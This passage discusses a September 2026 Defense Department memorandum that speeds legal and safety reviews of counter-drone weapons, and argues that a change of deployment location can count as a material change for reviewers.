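The same tension appears in a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. This is sound, since a missed threat can kill people, and so can a false alarm. Legal reviews should take no more than ten days, and the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. The memorandum doesn't change the rules for using the weapons, and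 a delivery counts as a success only if operators are trained to use the system lawfully and safely.

How well reviews work depends heavily on what reviewers treat as a material change. A counter-drone weapon that was safe at a remote desert base could be dangerous beside a busy airfield, even with the same software, crew and type of hostile drone. Reviewers who looked only at the equipment and the threat would miss the change in location.
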